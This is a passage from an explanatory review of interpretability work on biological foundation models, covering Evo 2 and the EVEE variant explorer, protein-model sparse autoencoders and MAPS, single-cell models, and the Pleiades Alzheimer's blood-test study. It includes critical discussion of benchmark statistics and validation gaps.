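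A quick replication on a small budget is weak evidence that the original was wrong. A more basic problem is that both studies would probably have found some correlation even if Evo 2 had learned nothing about evolution. Related species have similar DNA, and any network that gives similar inputs similar activations will place them near one another. Averaging over several stretches of each genome prevents a letter-by-letter comparison, but related species also tend to have similar overall composition, such as the proportion of G and C. A useful baseline would be how well these simple statistics predict evolutionary distance without a neural network.

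Distances are also a poor summary of an evolutionary tree, or phylogeny. Biologists want to know the order in which lineages split and the length of each branch. With 2,458 species there are about three million pairs, most of them distantly related, so a model that separates the major groups correctly can have a high correlation and still get the order of recent splits wrong. A stronger test would build a tree from the activations alone and count how many of its branches match those in the accepted tree. Even a perfect match would be a rediscovery, because Goodfire used the accepted tree as its standard.

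### EVEE

Other groups have since built tools on Evo 2's internals. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses probes to look for antibiotic resistance in DNA from mixed samples. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* describes new SAEs, also trained on layer 26, that help separate real DNA rearrangements from sequencing errors. The largest project of this kind is the Evo Variant Effect Explorer (EVEE), which Goodfire released in April 2026 as part of a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group.

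When a child seems to have a rare genetic disease, a laboratory reads the child's DNA and a counsellor looks up the variants in ClinVar. Roughly 2 million of the database's 4.2 million variants are labelled "uncertain significance", which gives a doctor little to act on. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes EVEE, which uses Evo 2 to estimate whether each variant causes disease and what it might disrupt.

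To estimate whether a variant causes disease, Goodfire runs Evo 2 on the normal sequence and on the sequence with the variant, and takes the difference between the activations at each position. A probe then has to turn differences at many positions into one score. The simplest way is to average them, but this loses information about which changes occur together. Suppose two mutations each alter two internal properties, A and B, across four positions:

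mutation 1: A = (1, 1, 0, 0), B = (1, 1, 0, 0)

mutation 2: A = (1, 1, 0, 0), B = (0, 0, 1, 1)

Properties A and B each average 0.5 for both mutations, so a probe given only the averages cannot distinguish the mutations. Covariance is the average of A × B minus the product of the two averages, and it distinguishes them because it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the first mutation, where A and B change in the same places, and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for the second, where they change in different places.

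EVEE's probe uses covariances of this kind. A study of melon genetics, *A Frozen Plant DNA Language Model for Computational Prioritization and Functional Annotation*, adapts the probe to a plant model and gives the steps in more detail. The adapted probe compresses the difference at each position from 768 numbers to 64, computes the covariances over selected positions on both strands of the DNA, reduces the influence of the largest ones, and converts the result into a probability that the variant is harmful. In a later benchmark of 9,841 variants in 60 genes, published by Goodfire, using covariances instead of averages raised the AUROC by about 0.05.

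EVEE's probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants from ClinVar. It reached 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although it was not trained on any. According to Goodfire, it outperformed the existing tools, including AlphaMissense, which is limited to mutations that change one building block of a protein. Evo 2's own scores had come fourth for coding variants, which suggests that the activations provide information that those scores do not. The comparison is not quite fair, because the probe, unlike the original scores, also learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled variants.

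### How to read an AUROC of 0.997

EVEE's AUROC of 0.997 measures how often it ranks a disease-causing variant above a harmless one, and many of these pairs are easy to rank. In ClinVar, mutations that cut a protein short usually cause disease and mutations that leave the protein unchanged are usually harmless, so a model can do well by recognising the type of mutation. Suppose there are two types, X and Y, where 90% of harmful variants are X and 90% of harmless ones are Y, and a model scores every X above every Y. In 81% of pairs, the harmful variant is an X and the harmless one is a Y, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 18%, both variants are the same type, and the model guesses right half the time. Its AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, even though it cannot distinguish between variants of the same type.

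Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026), in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, found that differences of this kind between parts of the genome had inflated the reported accuracy of leading models. In Arc's account of Evo 2 in farm animals, for example, the network's AUROC was 0.921 when harmful and harmless variants could be of different types, and 0.844 after researchers matched the types. Goodfire reports that EVEE's probe also leads its rivals within individual types, which easy pairs cannot explain. For a doctor with one uncertain variant, the accuracy within its type is more informative than the overall 0.997.

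Overlap between training and test data can also inflate such figures. *From conservation scores to language models*, a 2026 review, distinguishes two forms. In one, the same variant appears in both sets. In the other, the sets contain different variants of the same gene, and the model learns that variants in that gene usually cause disease. Researchers can prevent the second form by putting all variants of a gene, and of any similar genes, in the same set.

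ClinVar's labels are also not fully independent of earlier prediction tools, because clinical guidelines allow laboratories to count the score of an approved predictor, such as REVEL, as evidence when they classify a variant. A probe trained on these labels can therefore gain accuracy by learning to match the predictors' scores. This circularity could enter only through the probe, because Evo 2 was trained without medical labels and the only human genome in its training data was the standard reference.

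The best protection is to test against laboratory measurements. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of different changes to one gene and measure how each affects its function. Because the labels come from an experiment and every comparison is within one gene, a model gains nothing from copying other predictors or learning which genes are dangerous. *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification* supports using such measurements to judge how well a tool will do in the clinic. The preprint *EVEE* (2026) reports that the probe's performance carries over to these measurements for four genes, including BRCA1, in which harmful variants raise the risk of breast cancer. But all four genes are heavily studied, so the probe's training data may have included some of the same variants.

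The independent tests published so far are less favorable, though they mostly concern Evo 2's original scores rather than EVEE's probe. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) examines ACVRL1, a gene whose variants can cause a blood vessel disorder. Evo 2's AUROC was 0.797 on 309 variants, but only 13 of those were in the harmless group, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.66 to 0.92. On 39 variants that several tools had scored, Evo 2 had an AUROC of 0.708 and AlphaMissense 0.935. In *Benchmarking DNA Foundation Models*, Mathur and Sachidanandam found that Evo 2 missed some short-range signals, such as organisms' preference for certain three-letter groups over others with the same meaning. Its scores also changed with surrounding DNA that should have made no difference. They question whether such models are ready for clinical use. EVEE's probe may correct some of these weaknesses,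 but it reads the same network and could inherit others.

### From a score to an explanation

EVEE includes a second set of probes because a score does not tell a doctor or a biologist what a variant does. Goodfire trained these probes on normal DNA to recognise known biological annotations, such as splice sites (where a cell cuts out introns), the regions that control genes, and the parts of proteins with particular functions. EVEE runs the probes on the sequence with and without the variant and records how much each output changes. If the predicted probability of a splice site falls from 0.95 to 0.10, for example, the variant has probably destroyed the site. The full set of changes is the variant's disruption profile. The published EVEE dataset has about 4,900 probe outputs for each of 4,252,870 variants.

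Each variant's profile contains thousands of numbers, too many for people to read for every variant, so a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes a short explanation based on the profile, the disease score and information about the gene. Goodfire tested these explanations on 154 variants whose effects are well established. Another language model graded each explanation for accuracy, specificity and coverage of the mechanism. The average grade was 3.8 out of 5 when Claude had the disruption profiles and 2.8 when it had only basic information about the variant.

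The training data of the language model that wrote the explanations may have covered some of these well-known variants, but that would have helped it in both conditions, so the extra point does seem to come from the profiles. The test did not compare the profiles with the output of existing tools. SpliceAI, for instance, already predicts damage to the sites where introns are cut out, and giving its output to the same language model might have produced much of the improvement. Human experts did not grade the explanations, and a language model may give credit for confident detail that a geneticist would reject.

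The profile also may not explain the score it accompanies. One probe estimates whether the variant causes disease, and others estimate what it disrupts. All of them read the same activations, but the disease probe may not have used the disruption that the explanation mentions. A variant could score high because it lies in a gene with many harmful variants, while the explanation might attribute the danger to a small change in a nearby cutting site. The explanation is best read as a hypothesis about the variant, not as an account of how EVEE arrived at the score.

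As Goodfire acknowledges, these probes can find only known biology, because each one detects something that biologists have already labelled. If a variant causes disease by damaging a kind of control sequence that nobody has described, no probe exists for that sequence, and the variant's profile will be nearly flat or will show a change in the most similar known category. Goodfire suggests that SAEs could fill this gap. EVEE's own data might help to narrow the search, since the known categories do not explain the effect of a variant with a high disease score and a flat profile. Some of those high scores will be errors by the disease probe, but others might point to new mechanisms.

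EVEE would not exist under study-only use, because it uses Evo 2 by reading the network's activations. Goodfire had to run Evo 2 on every variant to obtain them, and the scores and explanations on the website come from those activations rather than from the network's next-letter predictions. A doctor who consults the website is still relying on what Evo 2 computed about a patient's variant, so an error in the network can become an error in the advice. This is also true when the result is one of the 4.2 million already stored, and a variant that is not in the table needs a new run.

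This is different from extracting a rule that a biologist can apply without the network, such as the distance at which two DNA sequences work together. EVEE has so far produced millions of predictions about individual variants but no such general rule. Still, if a laboratory confirmed a mechanism proposed in one of its explanations, biologists would know how that variant causes disease without relying on Evo 2. Goodfire calls experimental validation the necessary next step.

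## Reading protein and single-cell models

Researchers can check the features of a protein model more closely than those of Evo 2, because databases describe many proteins position by position, including which parts bind a metal ion, cross a membrane or belong to a known family. Researchers have also found many recognisable features in models of gene activity in single cells, but experiments have supported those findings less well.

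### What a protein language model learns from

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. There are 20 common amino acids, and biologists call each position in the chain a residue. To train a protein language model, developers hide some residues in millions of chains and have the model assign a probability to each amino acid at each hidden position. Training reduces the following quantity, as Yoo explains in *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a lecture on one such model:

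loss = − Σ log p(correct amino acid | visible residues)

The sum runs over the hidden positions. If the model gives the correct amino acid a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.1 at another, the loss is 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0.

Information about a protein's shape and function helps a model predict its residues, even though neither is an explicit part of the task. Suppose two residues far apart in the chain have opposite charges and touch when the protein folds. A mutation that reverses one charge may ruin the protein unless another mutation reverses the other. Across thousands of related proteins, the two positions therefore tend to change together, and a model that has learned this pairing can use one to predict the other. Residues that carry out an enzyme's chemical reaction rarely change, which also makes them easier to predict.

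There is good evidence that the models learn such pairings. According to *From conservation scores to language models*, up to 63% of the strongest links in some attention heads join residues that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review notes that this doesn't prove the model relies on structure for its predictions. Other research suggests that these models mostly store recurring patterns and pairings and do not learn the physics of folding.

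### Matching features to databases

Most of this work uses ESM-2, a family of protein language models that researchers at Meta released in 2022. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on all six layers of the smallest version, which has 8 million parameters. Each layer computes 320 numbers per residue, and its SAE rewrites them using 10,240 features. Simon and Zou compared every feature with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated protein database.

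They scored each match by combining two measures. Precision is the share of the residues activating a feature that really belong to the concept, and recall is the share of the concept that the feature finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall calculated by residue underrates features that activate on only a small part of a labelled region. One feature activates on just two residues in each tyrosine recombinase, a type of enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA. It made no false detections in the test set, but its recall was only 0.011 because the labelled region is hundreds of residues long, so its F1 would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculated recall by region, counting a region as detected if the feature activates at least once in it. This raises the feature's recall and F1 to 1.0.

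A feature counted as matching a concept if its F1 exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. Up to 2,548 features per layer passed, compared with at most 46 of the model's own neurons. This is partly because each SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. Still, about 25% of the features passed, compared with 14% of the neurons. The number of concepts covered is more informative, because the features matched up to 143 and the neurons only 15.

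Simon and Zou also shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though hundreds still tracked single amino acids, so the original Swiss-Prot matches depended on what ESM-2 had learned. This control is important because SAEs can find plausible features even in untrained language models.

The researchers also tested a few features by steering. Collagen, the main protein in tendons and skin, has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features track this repeat. When the researchers strengthened these features at one glycine, the model gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three residues away. Features that track glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers strengthened them. The model therefore uses the three repeat-tracking features to continue the pattern,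 though a very simple one.

*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used a larger ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters and discussed features from several layers between the 4th and the 28th. It compared features with the protein families in InterPro, which combines several protein databases. Many features activated strongly on only one family. For instance, one responds to the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin, but only weakly to similar helices elsewhere.

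Their other method does not require a known concept for each feature. They trained a simple classifier to predict where in the cell a protein ends up from its SAE features, then inspected the features with the largest weights. Several of the top features for the nucleus activate on nuclear localisation signals, short sequences that allow a protein to enter the nucleus. Biologists already knew about these signals, but the classifier was trained only on labels for the proteins' destinations. As Adams and colleagues argue, the method would have provided a strong hypothesis even if the signals had been unknown.

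The method can also show that a prediction has a simple explanation. Features that predicted whether a protein tolerates heat mostly tracked its amino acid composition, such as how little glutamine it contains, which can be measured without a neural network. Another feature helped predict that a protein sits in a membrane, but it activates mainly on runs of the amino acid alanine, and nobody knows why those should matter. Adams and colleagues suggest that this could reflect bias in the data, a fault in the SAE or the model, or an undiscovered mechanism.

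### From an unexpected activation to a missing label

When a feature activates on a protein that lacks the matching label, the feature may be wrong, or the database may be incomplete. Simon and Zou investigated one such case, feature f/939, which activates on a single residue in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes that break down certain molecules related to the building blocks of DNA. The residue helps hold a metal ion.

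Every protein that strongly activated f/939 had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, except one, B2GFH1. The sequence around its activated residue closely resembled the labelled Nudix boxes. Simon and Zou then found that its InterPro entry mentions a Nudix motif, and concluded that the Swiss-Prot label was missing.

This is a useful correction, but biologists had already found the motif without the feature and recorded it elsewhere. The check also involved no experiment. A laboratory could make the protein, replace the residue and measure whether the enzyme stops working.

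Another feature activates on bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Most of these proteins have no labelled binding sites, but in one that does, the sites lie right next to the residues that activate the feature. Simon and Zou proposed that the corresponding positions in the unlabelled proteins bind the same sugar compound and a magnesium ion. No database could settle this, and they acknowledged that it still needs validation.

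### The missing laboratory test

As of December 2026, no published laboratory experiment appears to have been designed to test a hypothesis that came from a protein model's features. Several studies come close. For example, *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with existing laboratory data. It finds that the more positions at which a mutation silences a feature with a known biological meaning, the more function the protein tends to lose.

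Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, used stability measurements for 412 protein domains, the parts of proteins that fold independently, to select 1,404 of an SAE's 40,960 features. They then calculated ESM-2's predictions from those features alone. On held-out domains, the median correlation with measured stability was 0.61, compared with about 0.43 for ESM-2's ordinary predictions. Some of the gain comes from selecting features with stability measurements, which ESM-2 had never seen. They also used the method to design more stable domains, but evaluated the designs only by computer. Similarly, steering in *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* increased an enzyme's predicted activity, and *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* proposes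 new residues that may stabilise nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments.

The largest effort so far is on ESMC, a successor to ESM-2 trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, released it with the ESM Atlas, which maps 6.8 billion protein sequences. The atlas groups proteins by 16,384 SAE features from layer 60 of the 80-layer model. AI agents wrote descriptions of the features and tested those descriptions on proteins the agents had not yet seen. According to Yoo, this process also drew on Swiss-Prot.

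In Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Sal Candido, a vice president at Biohub, gave an example of what the atlas can do. The function of TMEM65, a protein linked to mitochondrial disease, was unknown. In the atlas it resembled proteins that carry ions across membranes, and experiments have since identified it as a sodium-calcium exchanger. This is the most encouraging case, but Candido presented the experiments as outside confirmation, not as a test that Biohub arranged. Without a list of predictions made in advance, nobody can tell how many other such resemblances in the atlas are misleading.

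Biohub ran laboratory tests on proteins designed with ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on ESMC. Each was meant to bind one of five proteins involved in cancer and immunity. Between 36% and 88% of the small designs bound, depending on the target, as did 15–29% of those based on antibodies. Biohub found these designs by searching for sequences for which ESMFold2 gave good predictions, so the experiments tested those predictions and not anything learned from the features.

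### MAPS

The Mechanistic Atlas of Protein Sequences (MAPS) is the protein counterpart of EVEE and estimates whether replacing one amino acid causes disease. Like EVEE, it applies a covariance probe to the differences between a model's activations on the normal and altered sequences. It uses the largest ESMC model and keeps the 256 positions where the activations differ most in direction.

*MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC* (ching-goodfire) reports that the probe had an AUROC of 0.948 on 12,565 ClinVar variants. The test is stricter than most because the probe's training data included none of the 581 proteins tested, nor any close relative of them. The AUROC varied between proteins. Of the 161 with enough variants to assess, half had an AUROC above 0.966 and 19 had one below 0.8.

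A companion piece, *MAPS*, also by ching-goodfire, points out that the published MAPS results don't compare the probe with AlphaMissense, REVEL or similar tools on these variants. The 0.948 therefore shows that the probe works, but not that it improves on the tools doctors and researchers already have. On Goodfire's benchmark of 9,841 variants, AlphaMissense scored 0.963 and REVEL 0.949, both higher than every newly trained probe, although REVEL may have benefited from the circularity in ClinVar's labels. Combining the protein probe with one that reads Evo 2 did no better on that benchmark than the stronger of the two alone, so the two models seem to contain much the same information about these mutations.

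MAPS also has 159 probes for named properties, such as whether a residue lies inside the folded protein or binds a metal. They serve the same purpose as EVEE's disruption profiles. In a test with an older model, changes in 18 such properties predicted disease with an AUROC of only 0.669. Predictions based on the probabilities that a protein language model assigns to the normal and altered amino acids reached 0.873 without any training on disease labels, and adding the 18 properties raised this only to 0.879. A description based on these properties may still be correct, but it leaves out most of what makes the prediction accurate.

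Some of the named properties can also be predicted almost as well without the model. In the older version, a probe for an enzyme's active site had an AUROC of 0.945, but a classifier that knew only which amino acid occupied the position reached 0.919. The model contributed much more to recognising paired cysteines, which form bonds that hold a protein together. The probe scored 0.925 on that task, while the better of two simple classifiers scored 0.605.

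### What single-cell models contain

Researchers trained Geneformer and scGPT on snapshots of gene activity from tens of millions of individual cells, each covering thousands of genes. The models can predict genes that researchers have hidden from a snapshot. Some people call such models "virtual cells", implying that they contain a working simulation of a cell. A simulation should predict the effect of changing the cell, for example by silencing a gene.

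Kendiukhov trained SAEs on every layer of both models and obtained about 107,000 features. Depending on the layer, 29–59% of them matched entries in databases of gene functions, pathways and interactions. Kendiukhov then removed individual features and recorded how features in later layers responded. In Geneformer, removing a feature for DNA repair weakened a feature for the cell's response to DNA damage, which in turn affected a feature for the structures that separate chromosomes. Of the connections between labelled features, 53% joined features that shared at least one biological label.

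These tests show how the models compute, but the same connections did poorly as descriptions of cells. In Kendiukhov's comparison with gene experiments, they gave the right direction only 56.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Posner and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. In one, the models' attention patterns reflected which genes are active together rather than which genes control others. In the other, single-cell models did no better than simpler baselines at predicting the effects of altering genes.

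Suppose gene A switches on genes B and C. B and C will rise and fall together in ordinary cells, so when the level of one is hidden, a model can predict it very well from the other. If the model treats this correlation as causal, it will wrongly predict that silencing B reduces C. C will stay the same because A is still active.

Matches with databases are weak support for the idea of a virtual cell, because genes that take part in the same process are often active together. A model that had learned only which genes are active together would still have features for DNA repair and links between related processes.

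### The defenders' reply

Kendiukhov accepts that much of these models' knowledge is correlational and that at least the previous generation did not learn how genes regulate one another, but argues that researchers underestimate the models. A language model's text gives a fair idea of its abilities, but a single-cell model predicts only things like hidden genes and cell types. Its internal representations may contain a great deal that never appears in those predictions. This is a reasonable answer to the poor benchmark results, but it does less to explain the 56.4%, because that figure came from the connections inside the models.

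When Kendiukhov traced all 4,065 active features in one layer of Geneformer, eight of the 20 with the most connections had no label because they matched nothing in the databases. Researchers who study only labelled features would miss these and mostly recover known biology. The unlabelled features might represent unknown processes in cells, or they might just help the model calculate. Finding out which would take experiments on cells.

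Kendiukhov also found that strengthening certain late-layer features in Geneformer moved the model's representation of a cell towards maturity. This shows that the features affect how the model represents maturity, but it doesn't show that the corresponding genes make real cells mature. Geneformer and scGPT had also developed many of the same internal connections despite their different designs and training data, which is harder to dismiss as an accident of training. But genes that are active together in one large collection of cells are usually active together in another, so two models that had learned only those associations would probably agree as well.

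### Why the protein results are stronger

The share of recognisable features does not explain the difference. Fewer than 20% of InterPLM's features across layers matched Swiss-Prot concepts, while at least 29% of the single-cell features had a match. The two studies defined a match differently, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but they are no reason to expect the protein models to do better in experiments.

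One reason is that the protein studies usually made more modest claims. A Nudix box is a pattern in a sequence, so researchers can find it without a causal theory and confirm it using another database. A claim that one gene controls another, however, is about what would happen if someone intervened on the first gene.

Protein models have also done fairly well at predicting the effects of one kind of intervention, mutation, probably because of their training data. The proteins in the databases come from organisms that survived with them, and natural selection has removed many of the mutations that would have ruined these proteins. The sequences therefore contain indirect evidence about the effects of mutations, which would explain how a model with no disease labels could reach an AUROC of 0.873. Snapshots of ordinary cells contain much less evidence about the effects of silencing a gene. If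 this explanation is right, training single-cell models on cells whose genes researchers have deliberately altered should help more than adding more snapshots of ordinary cells.

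## Building a simple test from an opaque disease classifier

EVEE and MAPS need a large model whenever they assess a new variant. Researchers can also use a finding from a large model's internals to build a distilled model, which is simple, readable and works without the large one. The fullest published attempt involves Pleiades, a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described how Goodfire and Prima Mente, which built Pleiades, looked for the signals behind its diagnoses and turned one into a test with 11 inputs.

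### How Pleiades detects the disease

When a cell dies, enzymes cut up its DNA and some of the fragments enter the blood. Besides their sequence, these fragments carry information in their methylation and length. Methylation is a pattern of small chemical tags on the DNA that differs between cell types, such as neurons and immune cells. Length depends on how the DNA was packed in the cell, where it winds around spools of protein that shield it from the enzymes. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*, about 147 letters of DNA wrap around each spool and another protein holds about 20 more in place, so the most common fragment length in blood is about 167 letters.

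Prima Mente trained Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, each a letter or a methylation tag. The largest version, which Goodfire studied, has 7 billion parameters. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente added a classifier that summarizes Pleiades's activations for all the DNA fragments from each region of the genome, combines these summaries into one for the patient, and uses that to predict the diagnosis. Prima Mente trained the classifier on data from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had Alzheimer's, and those with and without the disease were similar in age and sex.

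### From activations to 11 inputs

Goodfire began with probes on the last layer of Pleiades, whose output goes to the classifier. The probes recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, and its position in the genome less well. This shows only that the layer contains the information. Length is also easy to recover because it is the number of letters in the input, which even an untrained network would probably retain.

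To find out what the classifier uses, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same layer and applied gradient attribution. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

Ablating the nine features would test this directly. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* mentions that the team ablated the main signals to look for subtler ones, but gives no figures. Attribution alone can mislead: in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) found that its conclusions depend strongly on the baseline and null model researchers choose. They also repeated their analysis on models with random weights,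 a control that would be useful for Pleiades.

Goodfire next compressed the activations to three dimensions, where fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length. The team looked for lengths where the curve bent unusually and singled out 147 and 167, the two that biologists already associated with the protein spools. The published account is inconsistent, reporting the least curvature at 167 in one place and peaks in curvature at 147 and 167 in another, so the curve is weak evidence that Pleiades treats those lengths specially.

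The researchers then left Pleiades behind and built the test in four steps:

1. They chose seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than the stretch that wraps around a spool. They computed each one in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate inputs.
2. Within each person, they replaced every measurement with its rank among the 354 regions. If a laboratory's equipment made all of one person's fragments look ten letters shorter, the ranks of the medians would not change.
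3. They selected inputs by bootstrapping. A bootstrap sample draws people at random from the training group and allows repeats, so some people appear twice and others not at all. The team selected inputs on 100 such samples and kept the 11 that came up in at least 90.
4. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each input x a weight w and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

P(Alzheimer's) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₁x₁₁))

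Anyone can read the 11 weights and see which measurements raised a patient's score. Short fragments featured heavily among the selected inputs.

Bootstrapping gives limited protection against chance findings. With 2,478 candidate inputs, about 25 would pass a 1-in-100 significance test even if none were related to Alzheimer's. An accidental difference among the 81 people will also recur in most samples drawn from them, so only a test on new people can show whether the 11 inputs work.

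"Distillation" often means training a small model to imitate a large one, but Goodfire reports how well the regression predicts diagnoses, not how often it agrees with Pleiades. The regression's success is therefore evidence that fragment length is informative about Alzheimer's, but not that Pleiades reaches its diagnoses in the same way.

### What 25 people can show

Goodfire tested the regression on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, which differed in age, method of diagnosis, and possibly sample handling. For comparison, the team applied the same selection procedure to methylation measurements and to estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

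| Inputs | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell-type estimates | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and cell-type estimates | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |
| Final classifier, on Parkinson's disease | 0.51 | 0.41–0.62 |

The intervals are wide because, with only 25 people, each one has a large effect on the AUROC. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the test ranked the patient higher in about 122 of them. Each patient appears in 13 pairs, so moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.08. By a standard formula, narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side would require more than 300 people, half of them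 with the disease.

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, so the test probably does better than guessing, but its true AUROC could be anywhere from nearly useless to nearly excellent. The data do not establish that length is better than methylation. If the errors in the two figures were independent, the difference of 0.23 would have an interval from about −0.09 to 0.55, which includes zero. Both figures come from the same people, so a direct comparison might be more precise, but Goodfire does not report one. The improvement from 0.78 to 0.84 is even smaller, and the best of several combinations tried on the same 25 people tends to look better than it is.

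The Parkinson's result is clearer. With each of the three kinds of input, its interval lies entirely below the one for Alzheimer's, so the classifier does not seem to detect brain disease in general. It could still be detecting something other than disease, such as a difference in how staff handled samples from Alzheimer's patients and samples from healthy people. A Parkinson's data set collected in another way would not contain that difference.

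### Disease or sample handling

Fragment length is especially sensitive to handling. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* compared seven kits for extracting DNA from blood and found that fragment size varied significantly between them. In 219 clinical samples, fragments were shorter in blood processed immediately than in archived samples, probably because blood cells burst and release longer DNA when processing is delayed. *The ctDNA Paradigm*, a 2026 review, reports that damaged red cells or poor separation of the plasma can also alter fragment patterns.

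Suppose a memory clinic processes its patients' blood immediately, while samples from healthy volunteers wait for a courier. The patients' fragments will look shorter, the pattern Goodfire associates with Alzheimer's. Ranking the regions within each person removes a shift that affects every region equally, but not contamination that affects some regions more than others.

There are also reasons to doubt that handling explains the result. The regression worked to some extent in a second cohort, so the same difference in handling would have to occur in both. Careful collection also seems to limit the effect of handling. In a trial with 23 healthy volunteers, part of the comparison of kits, fragment size did not differ significantly between three standard protocols with delays from under one hour to 72 hours. Goodfire acknowledges that length may reflect a confounding factor and that only experiments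 can establish a biological mechanism. A larger study could address much of the doubt by having the same staff process patients' and volunteers' blood in the same way, without knowing whose it was.

### How new the finding was

Goodfire calls fragment patterns a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's. The new step was to apply them systematically to Alzheimer's, since they had already been studied in other diseases. Fragment length is one of the most thoroughly studied properties of DNA in the blood of cancer patients, whose tumours generally shed shorter fragments than healthy cells do. Goodfire cites this research and drew on it when choosing the seven measures. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared fragment lengths in 48 stroke patients and 20 healthy people. By 2025 a review, *Circulating Cell-free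 DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, was discussing fragment patterns in neurodegenerative disease.

An analyst with the same blood data could have taken that step without Pleiades, by trying length, methylation and cell-type estimates in turn and comparing the results. Each regression takes little computing. Goodfire claims only that interpretability helps decide which hypotheses to test first. This is more valuable when each test is expensive, and Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers and limited laboratory time. But the study does not measure how much time was saved by examining Pleiades's internals.

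Goodfire wrote in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way, and its account for customers promised a publication on experimental validation. Neither the larger-cohort results nor the publication seems to have appeared by December 2026. The abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, the Pleiades paper at the 2026 ICML conference, does not mention a larger Alzheimer's study. In July, Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page still described the result as the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That description is not yet justified, because the signal has passed only one test, on 25 people.

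Any new blood test for Alzheimer's also has competition. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026) notes that US regulators cleared four such tests between May 2025 and September 2026. The first measures the ratio of two proteins linked to the disease. A test based on fragment length will therefore be useful to doctors mainly if it adds information to a protein test or costs much less.

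### An algorithm extracted from scGPT

Goodfire took an idea from Pleiades and built the test from ordinary measurements. Researchers can also copy part of the model itself, as Kendiukhov (2026) did with the single-cell model scGPT in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*. The extracted algorithm orders blood cells by maturity, from stem cells to fully developed cells, and distinguishes between cell types. Kendiukhov describes it as the first competitive, biologically useful algorithm extracted from a foundation model through interpretability.

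The algorithm starts with x, the activity of 1,200 genes in a cell. Kendiukhov took fixed matrices from scGPT's attention heads, averaged them over its early, middle and late layers, and computed

f(x) = (xA_early − xA_middle, xA_middle − xA_late)

This gives 2,400 numbers. A small trained adaptor reduces them to ten, so that the angle between two cells reflects the number of steps between them in biologists' tree of cell development. Another small model then predicts the answer to each question, such as whether an immune cell is a CD4 or a CD8 T cell.

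Kendiukhov compared the extracted algorithm with the usual way of using scGPT, which is to run every cell through the whole network and train a classifier on the resulting activations. The extracted algorithm did significantly better on six of eight measures. Its AUROC for separating CD4 from CD8 cells was 0.856, compared with 0.817, and the evaluation took 3.4 minutes instead of 118.

However, scGPT is not hard to beat. Researchers at Microsoft found that scGPT and Geneformer were worse than conventional methods at grouping cells by type, and sometimes worse than a basic selection of genes. A small network that Kendiukhov trained directly on gene activity identified developmental stages better than the extracted algorithm did (a balanced accuracy of 0.504 against 0.468), but it was worse at separating CD4 from CD8 cells.

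The algorithm's clearest lead was in ordering cells by maturity. When direction is ignored, its average correlation with the accepted order was 0.439, compared with 0.331 for the best established method. But the adaptor's training targets and the standard for scoring the order both came from biologists' account of blood development. The established methods did not train on those targets, so the comparison favoured the extracted algorithm. The algorithm also reversed the order of cells in 29% of evaluations. The 88 test splits came from only 15 donors.

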